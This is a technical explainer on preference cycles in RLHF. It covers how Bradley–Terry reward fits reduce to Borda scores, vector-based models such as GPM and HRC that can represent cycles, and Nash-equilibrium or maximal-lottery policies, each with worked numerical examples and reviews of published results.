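The arithmetic is the same if people or judge models replace the criteria. In the population version, given by Liu and colleagues, a third of people hold each of the three rankings in the first table, so two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A pairwise judge trained to predict a randomly chosen person's preference should reproduce this cycle, and a more accurate judge will reproduce it more closely.

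A panel of three language-model judges that votes on each pair can cycle in the same way, even if each judge is consistent. Averaging fixed scores from the judges would rule out cycles, but a judge that spreads its scores from 1 to 10 would have more influence than one that gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8.

How often cycles occur depends on how much the members disagree. Suppose each of three voters picks one of the six possible rankings of A, B and C at random, an assumption that social choice theorists call impartial culture. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A only if the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle can also happen in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

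As the number of voters grows, the probability rises to a limit of 8.8%. In that limit, the three majority margins behave like normally distributed variables, and the covariances that Liu and colleagues calculate imply a correlation of −1/3 between each pair. The probability that all three have the same sign is 1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) = 0.088. This is well below the 25% for coin flips because a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, which makes a cycle less likely. A panel of consistent but randomly disagreeing judges should therefore produce cycles in 6 to 9% of triples, so the 25% rate is the wrong baseline for such a panel.

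### Why more responses make a cycle nearly certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For three labelers with random rankings, a simple proof is to divide the responses into non-overlapping groups of three. Each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the probability that none does is (17/18) raised to the number of groups.

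| Responses | Non-overlapping groups of three | Guaranteed probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 30 | 10 | 44% |
| 120 | 40 | 90% |

The true probabilities are higher, because the proof leaves out overlapping triples. Eight responses form 56 triples, and on average 3.1 of them are cyclic.

A cycle among some of the responses matters less if one response still beats all the others. Under the same assumptions, the probability that such a winner exists falls much more slowly than the probability of a cycle rises. With three labelers, it falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

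Random rankings are an extreme assumption, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each next choice from the remaining responses in the same way. The theorem still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

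This result is weaker evidence about human preferences than it first appears, because the cycles in the theorem come from the majority votes of a panel whose size stays fixed while the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks one response above another with probability λ/(λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry probability with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A very large population of such labelers therefore has no cycles, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly.

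For example, if three responses have weights 2.25, 1.5 and 1, the population prefers each response to the next-best one with probability 0.6. A panel of three labelers will still produce a cycle 4.2% of the time, but this rate falls toward zero as the panel grows. If the panel members are the only people whose preferences matter, the theorem applies directly. If they are a sample from a larger population, as annotators usually are, the cycles are sampling error, and hiring more annotators would remove them.

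The strength of the guarantee also depends on the limits on the weights. For three labelers, the proof shows only that each triple of responses forms a cycle in a given direction with probability at least (A²/6B²)³, where A and B are the lowest and highest weights allowed. If the best response may have ten times the weight of the worst, this bound is about 5 in a billion, so it is of little use unless there are hundreds of millions of responses. The real probability is usually far higher, but the theorem doesn't show how high it is for the 4 to 16 responses in a typical training group.

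Labelers in the model also rank independently of one another, but real disagreement often has more structure. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person prefers whichever one is closer to their own ideal length. With an odd number of people, the majority agrees with the person whose ideal is in the middle, so its preferences never cycle, however many responses there are. Cycles require people to disagree about more than one thing at once. That is plausible for an open question, where some readers want detail, others want brevity and others care about tone, but less so for a question with a checkable answer.

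Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results mostly concern many responses, while labelers typically rank only a few. In a simulation with three responses, they replace the random voters with populations in which the share holding each of the six possible rankings is chosen at random. About 6% of these populations had cyclic preferences. Researchers have also documented a cycle in a real electorate, though such cases appear to be rare.

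### One judge with several rankings

A single judge may behave like a panel if it applies different rankings on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven language models with public weights. Each model compared all pairs from a set of 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the items and sampled each comparison repeatedly.

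They first asked whether one score per item plus random noise could explain the choices. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, such a model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. They measured the average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall a single-score model would produce by chance. The AI models' shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

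Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle, because the margins can break it while the order stays consistent. A violation rules out Bradley–Terry and similar models, but a single ranking could also violate the condition if choices are noisier on some pairs than on others.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each comparison uses one set of scores, drawn at random according to fixed weights. The choice then depends on those scores or, with some probability, is a coin flip. They reported an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one set of scores has all the weight and 2 if two sets share it equally. On the runaway-car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

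Human answers to the same dilemmas gave 2.57. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Condorcet's paradox requires this kind of disagreement, which a single average ranking hides.

Some components represent recurring errors rather than different values. City populations have a correct order, for example, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of them produced several conflicting rankings. It placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the main one. Nearly 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of triples overall.

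To check that the mixture was not just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small or absent gains on jokes and city populations to a lack of multiple rankings in those tasks. Their own estimates don't fit that explanation, since OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 for city populations and five of the seven models had more than one ranking for jokes. The largest estimates deserve caution, because the method recovered up to four components well in synthetic data but did worse with five.

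The predictions show that a mixture is a useful description of these models' choices, but they don't show that a model contains separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that they have no independent evidence for the components. The items were jokes, people, cities and isotopes, so the result applies to judges of written responses only by analogy.

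The limit of 2 also applies to these mixtures, however many rankings they contain. Counting the triples that exceed it would therefore directly test whether a judge is switching between consistent rankings or using a rule that changes with the pair.

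## What does a reward model learn from cyclic preferences, and what can represent them?

When a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to cyclic preferences, the fit converges as usual and gives no warning of the cycles. It returns one number per response, and those numbers put at least one pair in every cycle in the wrong order. Which pairs are wrong depends on the margins in the preference table and on how often the annotators or the judge compared each pair, which is unrelated to preference.

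### What the fit has to match

Suppose the data contain n(i,j) comparisons between responses i and j, and response i won a share P(i≻j) of them. The fit chooses the rewards r that maximise the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σ n(i,j) · [P(i≻j) · ln σ(r_i − r_j) + P(j≻i) · ln σ(r_j − r_i)]

where the sum runs over all pairs. Raising r_i a little changes L at the rate Σ_j n(i,j) · [P(i≻j) − σ(r_i − r_j)]. At the maximum this rate is zero for every response, so

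Σ_j n(i,j) · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n(i,j) · P(i≻j)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the number it actually had. The fit must therefore match each response's total wins, but it can be wrong about any individual pair.

If every pair meets equally often, the n's cancel and each response's total is the sum of its win probabilities. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so it has a higher predicted total. The predicted totals equal the observed ones, so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, the average win probability against the others. This is why the fit to Bertrand and colleagues' three players ranked the wrong one first.

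### The running example

In the running example, A wins 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 comparisons, C wins 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and B wins 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. By symmetry, the rewards for A, C and B have the form +a, 0 and −a, and A's total requires σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.3. This gives a = 0.42, so the rewards are +0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Pair | Judge | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
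| B over C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Bradley–Terry ranks A first here because A's easy win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. It ranks C above B because C has more wins in total. The resulting order, A, C, B, gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairs. The order A, B, C would get only one wrong, but Bradley–Terry can't choose it because B has fewer total wins than C.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise these rewards. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, τ = 1 leads to 48% A, 31% C and 21% B, and τ = 0.1 leads to 98% A. Without a penalty, the policy always answers A, even though the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time.

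### How data collection picks the winner

If the developers compare A with C more often than they compare the other two pairs, those comparisons count for more in A's total, and A loses most of them. Setting r_A = r_C in the fitting condition shows that C gets the highest reward once the developers compare A with C more than 2.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Even B can get the highest reward if they instead compare each of the other pairs more than four times as often as A with B.

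| Comparisons of A–B : B–C : C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Policy settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | +0.42 | −0.42 | 0 | A |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | +0.06 | −0.41 | +0.35 | C |
| 1 : 10 : 10 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | B |

The judge's probabilities are the same in all three rows.

Such imbalances arise naturally when the trainer draws both responses in a pair from the policy, because each pair then appears in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities. A policy that gives C ten times the probability of A or B produces the last row, where the top reward goes to B, which beats C. In general, the fit favours whatever beats the policy's usual answer. If the policy has settled on A, new data will favour C, and if it then settles on C, new data will favour B. Retraining the reward model after each round can therefore move the top reward around the cycle.

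Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its data, so developers have to retrain it as the policy changes. In the ideal case, a pairwise preference model doesn't depend on that policy, because it estimates each pair separately. Ten times as many comparisons of A with C would make the estimate of P(A≻C) more precise, but it would still be 0.4. With limited data, a preference model will also be less accurate on pairs that were rare in its training data.

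Real reward models compute rewards from text with shared parameters instead of fitting a separate number to each response, and many prompts supply only one or two comparisons. The fitting condition then applies to features of responses. Suppose the last layer has one weight for each of three styles of answer. The fitted model's predicted total wins for each style will match the actual total across the dataset, so the fit loses a cycle among styles just as it loses a cycle among responses.

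When preferences form a nearly balanced cycle, a small change in the mix of annotators can change which answer gets the highest reward. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of almost equal size whose preferences together form a cycle. One group always prefers y2 to y1, another always prefers y1 to y3, and the third always prefers y3 to y2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the group that prefers y2 to y1 is slightly smaller than the others, y1 gets the highest reward. If it is slightly larger, y2 does, and a policy that simply maximises reward switches from always answering y1 to always answering y2.

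A KL penalty makes the jump much smaller. If the group that dislikes y1 is one percentage point below a third, the rewards are only about +0.01, 0 and −0.01. With τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy outputs y1 37% of the time, y3 33% and y2 30%.

### Trouble without a cycle

As in Bertrand and colleagues' example, totals can mislead even when one response beats all the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y and Z with probability 0.6 each, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Y beats Z every time, so Y's total is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 against 1.2 for X, and the reward model puts Y first. No annotator ranks Z first, but if the developers leave it out of the data, the reward model puts X first.

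The reward model can't distinguish the two groups because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and connects it with the Borda count. The connection follows from the fitting condition, because the fit depends only on the groups' pooled win rates and, with equal sampling, ranks responses by the average of those rates.

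Munos and colleagues argue that maximising reward can conflict with preference even when Bradley–Terry describes the preferences perfectly. The conflict can arise when the choice is between policies that mix responses. Suppose one policy always gives an answer with reward 0, and another gives an answer with reward +10 a fifth of the time and one with reward −1 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.2, but it wins only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 42% of comparisons against the first. There is no conflict if the policy is free to give one response all the probability, since the response with the highest reward is preferred to every other more than half the time.

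Policies face choices like this because one network answers every prompt. A training step that greatly improves a fifth of the answers and slightly worsens the rest raises the average reward, though people would prefer the old answer on most prompts. Whether the step is good depends on how much a gap of ten units matters to the people concerned, but in a Bradley–Terry model such a gap means only that one answer wins almost every time.

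### Splitting the table into a score and a cycle

It is possible to separate what a score can express from what it can't. The starting point is the log-odds of each comparison, s(i,j) = ln[P(i≻j)/P(j≻i)], which under Bradley–Terry would equal the difference in rewards. Give each response a score f equal to its average log-odds against all the responses, counting itself as zero. The difference f(i) − f(j) is the transitive part of the table, and what remains is the cyclic part:

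s(i,j) = f(i) − f(j) + c(i,j)

Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) uses a version of it for continuous embeddings and proves that the split is unique. Since s(i,j) = −s(j,i), the scores f average to zero, so each response's cyclic part also averages to zero. Averaging the difference between any two such splits shows that their scores differ only by a constant, which cancels in f(i) − f(j).

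In the running example the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B and 0.41 for both B over C and C over A.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The scores are A +0.60, C 0 and B −0.60, and the cyclic part is the same on every link. The cyclic part accounts for 58% of the table's squared log-odds.

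If the judge returned 0.9 on all three links, each response would win 1.0 comparisons in total, so the Bradley–Terry rewards would all be equal. The fitted model would predict 50% for every pair, as it would for a judge with no preferences. The same would happen if the judge returned 1.0 on all three links. With equal rewards, a policy trained with a KL penalty would stay at the reference policy.

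The score f and the Bradley–Terry reward usually rank responses in the same order, but they can disagree because f averages log-odds while Bradley–Terry matches win totals. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, and C beats A with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.75. Bradley–Terry ranks C first because its win total is 1.40, compared with 1.34 for A. The score f ranks A first because a probability of 0.99 has very large log-odds. With four or more responses, a table can be purely cyclic in log-odds and still have unequal win totals, so the fitted reward differs between responses.

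The split between quality and cycle also depends on the mix of responses being averaged. If C makes up ten twelfths of the population and A and B one twelfth each, the weighted scores are B +0.15, C 0 and A −0.15, the same order that Bradley–Terry gave in the last row of the sampling table. A developer who calls a judge 58% cyclic therefore needs to say which population of responses the figure describes.

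### The General Preference Model

A pairwise judge can represent any cycle because it reads both responses together, but it needs a separate call for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the General Preference Model (GPM), which processes each response once, alone, and still represents cycles. It gives each response a vector instead of a number, and combines two vectors with a formula whose result changes sign when the vectors are swapped.

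In the smallest version, each response gets two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds that the first response beats the second are

s(y≻y') = a·b' − b·a'

Swapping the responses turns s into −s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the model has no position bias. Mathematicians call a form with this property skew-symmetric. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which b is always 1, since then s = a − a'. (Zhang and colleagues give the formula with opposite signs in two places, and the version here follows their definition.)

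If every vector has length one, s is the sine of the angle from the first vector counterclockwise to the second. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each response is 120° behind the next, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with log-odds of sin 120° ≈ 0.87 and a probability of 0.70.

Vectors of other lengths can reproduce the running example exactly. Take A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 2.20) and C = (0, −0.41). Then:

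- A over B: 1 × 2.20 − 0 × (−1) = 2.20, a probability of 0.9.
- B over C: (−1) × (−0.41) − 2.20 × 0 = 0.41, a probability of 0.6.
- C over A: 0 × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41, a probability of 0.6.

The full model gives each response several such pairs of numbers and adds up the results. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which responses can form a cycle. A small extra network, the scale gate, sets each plane's weight based on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also scale each response's vector to length one to keep training stable. With only one plane, three vectors of equal length can form the running example's cycle but can't match its margins, whatever the scale. If the two weaker links have equal log-odds, the strongest link's log-odds can be at most twice as large, but in the example they are more than five times as large.

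Zhang and colleagues prove that a vector of 2n numbers per response is always enough to represent the preferences among n responses. In their construction, the first n numbers identify the response and the other n store its row in the table of log-odds, with each value halved. This proves that suitable vectors exist, but a trained network has to produce each vector from the text of one response, without seeing its opponents.

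If the model has enough planes to fit every pair, the sampling frequencies no longer matter, for the same reason as with a pairwise judge. With too few planes, it has to compromise between pairs, giving more weight to those sampled more often. The idea of a skew-symmetric preference is much older than language models. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies with GPM's scores, it comes from a generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory that allows cycles.

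### Adding the score back

Huang and colleagues point out that a one-plane GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The responses in a cycle must be spread all the way round the circle, and any response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it. A one-plane GPM therefore cannot represent the table from Liu and colleagues, in which a fourth response beats three others that form a cycle. Two planes are enough, since one can represent the cycle and the other can put the fourth response ahead of it.

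They also claim that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles leave no room for a winner, but their proof doesn't establish this. It places the responses in the same circle in every plane and shows that no further vector beats them all. But with two or more planes, the same log-odds would fit into one plane, leaving another free for the winner. They use this arrangement to prove their claim about two planes.

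Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each response an ordinary reward as well as a GPM vector, and adds the two contributions:

s(y≻y') = r(y) − r(y') + vᵀWv'

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the last term has the same form as GPM. The formula mirrors the Hodge decomposition, and the running example shows how. Set the rewards to +0.60, 0 and −0.60, put the vectors of A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°, and scale the cyclic term by 1.16. Each link then gets 1.00 from the cycle and its own share from the rewards, which reproduces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

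A reward is a GPM plane in which one coordinate is constant, so HRC is a GPM with one plane reserved for ranking, and is no more general. Reserving a plane may make ranking easier to learn, because a large enough reward can rank a response above all the responses in any cycle. Huang and colleagues clip the rewards to a fixed range, which limits how far above a cycle a response can be.

| Model | Numbers per response | Can it hold the running example? | Model calls for 8 responses |
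|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | No | 8 |
| GPM, one plane, vectors of length one | 2 | The cycle, but not the margins | 8 |
| GPM, one plane, vectors of any length | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| HRC, one plane | 3 | Yes | 8 |
| Pairwise judge, both orders | None (reads both responses) | Yes | 56 |

The two terms separate ranking from cycles only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked this for a one-plane HRC and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length one. They acknowledge that the "cyclic" term may include some of the ranking, so its size in a trained HRC doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are.

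### Accuracy on cyclic data

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt where A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third, and labeled each pair by the criterion used to compare it. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, and they trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on each.

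| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but no reward can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right. If the test contains all three pairs of each cycle, the maximum accuracy is 67%, and three of the four scores come close to it.

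GPM's perfect scores confirm that a network can learn vectors that represent cycles, which the existence proof did not establish. The scores are weak evidence about new prompts, because the test used different comparison pairs from the same dataset as training. The cycles are also artificial, because the researchers switched criteria from one pair to the next, and there may be no single judge or annotator who made all three choices.

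Huang and colleagues used the same source for a harder test, adding a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. HRC and a two-plane GPM both first learned the three pairs that involve this dominant response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. A one-plane GPM failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts. Huang and colleagues don't report final accuracies for the individual models. A reward model could get at most five of the six pairs right (83%), because it can rank the dominant response first but must get at least one pair in the cycle wrong.

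### Accuracy on ordinary data

Both groups also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons from the Skywork reward data and tested them on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four answers. The scores below are averages over each benchmark's categories. For GPM and HRC, they are from the best of the tested vector sizes.

| Test, base model and experimenters | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
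|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

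The only large gain, 7.4 points for GPM on Gemma-2B, mostly disappears in the replication. GPM scored about the same in both experiments, but the Bradley–Terry baseline was 4.9 points higher when Huang and colleagues trained it. The loss function may explain the higher baseline. Huang and colleagues divided every model's score by the same temperature, 0.1, before applying the logistic function, while Zhang and colleagues describe this setting only for GPM. Choosing the best vector size after seeing the scores also favours GPM and HRC, since Bradley–Terry has only one size.

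The remaining gain of about one or two points for HRC over Bradley–Terry is unlikely to come from cycles. RewardBench has one pair per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. In RewardBench 2, a model has to rank a correct answer above the incorrect ones. A scalar reward could therefore, in principle, get 100% on both benchmarks.

Extra flexibility is the more likely source. GPM and HRC have more output parameters than a scalar model, and their scale gate adjusts the score to the prompt. But the experiments don't isolate this effect either, because changes unrelated to cycles move the scores by similar amounts. For a one-plane GPM on Gemma-2B, dropping the length-one constraint raised Zhang and colleagues' RewardBench average from 80.3% to 81.8%. Removing the gate from HRC lowered Huang and colleagues' score by 1.1 points with Gemma-2B and one plane, but raised it by 0.4 points with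 Llama-3.1-8B and two planes.

Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category of RewardBench 2, where several answers are correct and the model must prefer them to the wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.51% there and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. Every score they report in this category is a multiple of 1/102, so the category almost certainly has 102 questions, and HRC got one more right than Bradley–Terry.

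A fair test would compare GPM or HRC with a scalar model that has the same number of extra parameters and the same gate, using fresh prompts for which one judge had compared every pair in a group. It would score the cyclic triples separately from the rest. If their advantage appeared only on the cyclic triples, cycles would explain it. On AlpacaEval, fewer than 3% of triples were closed cycles, and a scalar model gets only one pair in three wrong on those. At that rate, a perfect model of cycles would improve overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

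## What counts as the best policy when preferences cycle?

In the running example, each response loses to another, so any policy that always gives the same response loses to some other policy. The Nash equilibrium policy mixes responses so that no other policy beats it more than half the time.

### The game and its guarantee

Munos and colleagues define the equilibrium through a game between two players. For a given prompt, each player submits a policy. The judge compares a response drawn from the first policy with one drawn from the second, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning:

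P(π≻π') = E[P(y≻y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π'

The two payoffs always add up to 1. The first player looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π≻π')

Let v be the win rate that this policy guarantees. By von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928), v is also the lowest win rate to which an opponent can hold the first player. Both players choose from the same policies and face the same judge, so the highest win rate the opponent can guarantee itself is also v, and the lowest to which it can hold the first player is 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

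The argument requires only that preferences satisfy P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1, so it holds for any general preference. It also assumes that players can mix responses freely on each prompt, which a real network can do only approximately.

### Solving the running example

Call the amount by which a win probability exceeds one half its margin. A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.1, and C beats A by 0.1. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. It must not lose to a rival that always gives the same response, which sets three conditions:

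- Against A, C gains 0.1 and B loses 0.4, so 0.1c ≥ 0.4b.
- Against B, A gains 0.4 and C loses 0.1, so 0.4a ≥ 0.1c.
- Against C, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.1, so 0.1b ≥ 0.1a.

Together these give 4a ≥ c ≥ 4b ≥ 4a, so 4a = c = 4b. The only solution is A 1/6, B 1/6 and C 2/3. The table shows a check of this solution from the rival's side.

| Rival always answers | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Rival's win rate |
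|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.083 + 0.150 + 0.267 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.017 + 0.083 + 0.400 = 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 + 0.067 + 0.333 = 0.5 |

A rival that mixes the three responses gets an average of these win rates, which is also 0.5.

In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets two thirds because A beats B so easily, not because C is especially good. If A beat B with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, A's share would fall from 17% to 14% and C's would rise to 71%. A would do better against any policy that sometimes answers B, so the mixture would need more C to hold A's win rate to one half. A response can therefore lose probability because it improved, which is odd and a real drawback of defining the best policy by its worst case.

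### Where the idea comes from

The equilibrium comes from social choice theory, the study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. There it is called a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, credit the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984). A candidate's payoff against another is the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. Dividing this by twice the number of voters gives the margin used above, so the lottery and the equilibrium are the same.

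Rosset and colleagues cite Miroslav Dudík and colleagues (2015) for another name, the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues studied contextual dueling bandits, in which a learner picks two options for each situation and finds out only which one won. Rosset and colleagues also use the name "minimax winner", citing Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1973), but the rule usually named after those two picks the single candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the running example, that rule ties A with C, since each loses its worst comparison by 60 to 40, while the mixture doesn't lose to any candidate.

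Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language-model training in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then proved that its solution is the maximal lottery, provided that the preference probabilities count half of the people who are indifferent between two responses toward each one. Recorded choices meet this condition when indifferent people pick at random, but not when they tend to pick the first response shown.

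The equilibrium is almost always unique. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), several equilibria can arise only when the table contains degenerate ties. For a short list of responses, linear programming finds the equilibrium quickly. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to approach the equilibrium through samples.

### When the equilibrium mixes

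Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other. Always giving the Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives something else, so it is the only policy that no other policy beats. Without a Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so the equilibrium is a mixture. A table can therefore contain a cycle and still have a single response as its equilibrium. In their example with four responses, the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

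A mixed equilibrium needs at least three responses. If a policy mixes only two, one of them beats the other, so a rival that always gives the better one ties when the policy gives the same response and wins when it gives the other.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to cases where a group of responses beats all the others. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and in the running example it contains all three responses. Liu and colleagues had already proved that the equilibrium never uses a response outside the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency. Shi and colleagues asked whether this property would still hold if the payoff were a function of the win probability instead of the probability itself.

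They find two conditions that are necessary and sufficient for Smith consistency when the payoff function is continuous at one half. The payoff for a probability below one half must be lower than the payoff for a tie, and the payoffs for P and 1 − P must add up to twice the payoff for a tie. The log-odds ln[P/(1−P)] meet both conditions. The log-odds game extends ordinary reward maximisation to cyclic preferences, and reduces to it when Bradley–Terry holds. They show that a payoff based only on the winner of each pair is also Smith consistent, although it isn't continuous at one half.

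These payoffs all limit the policy to the same set of responses, but they divide the probability differently.

| Payoff in the running example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| Win or lose only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The theory doesn't show that two thirds is the right share for C. Smith consistency is a reason to exclude some responses, and the choice of payoff determines the shares of the others.

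Shi and colleagues see their result as evidence of robustness, because a trained judge only approximates people's preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium stays the same even if the judge gets every margin wrong, as long as it gets the winner of each pair right. They also warn that in several preference models in use, P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) may not add up to 1. A policy trained on such a model may produce responses outside the Smith set, unless the trainer averages the verdicts over both answer orders.

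### Equilibrium against Borda score

Without a KL penalty, Bradley–Terry training on evenly sampled pairs picks the Borda winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this selection rule as the maximal Borda rule from social choice theory. In the running example, A wins with a Borda score of 0.65, against 0.5 for C and 0.35 for B.

Now suppose that the options include ten near-copies of C, such as ten phrasings of the same answer. Each copy ties with the others and does as well as C against A and B. There are now 12 options, and each response's Borda score is its average over the 11 others:

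- B: (0.1 + 10 × 0.6) / 11 = 0.555
- each copy of C: (0.6 + 0.4 + 9 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.5
- A: (0.9 + 10 × 0.4) / 11 = 0.445

B has moved from last to first, although the preferences among A, B and C have not changed. Comparing C with the other two responses ten times as often had the same effect, also giving B the highest fitted reward.

The equilibrium still gives A and B one sixth each and the copies of C two thirds in total. The win rates of A and B against the mixture depend only on how often the policy gives some version of C. A copy of C ties with the other copies, so its win rate is also still one half. The policy can therefore divide the two thirds among the copies in any way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this property clone-consistency. It matters for language models because a policy often gives the same answer in many wordings.

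| Case | Highest Borda score | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | A | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
| With ten copies of C | B | A 1/6, B 1/6, copies of C 2/3 in total |
| 60% of people rank X, Y, Z and 40% rank Y, Z, X | Y | X |
| The same people, without Z | X | X |

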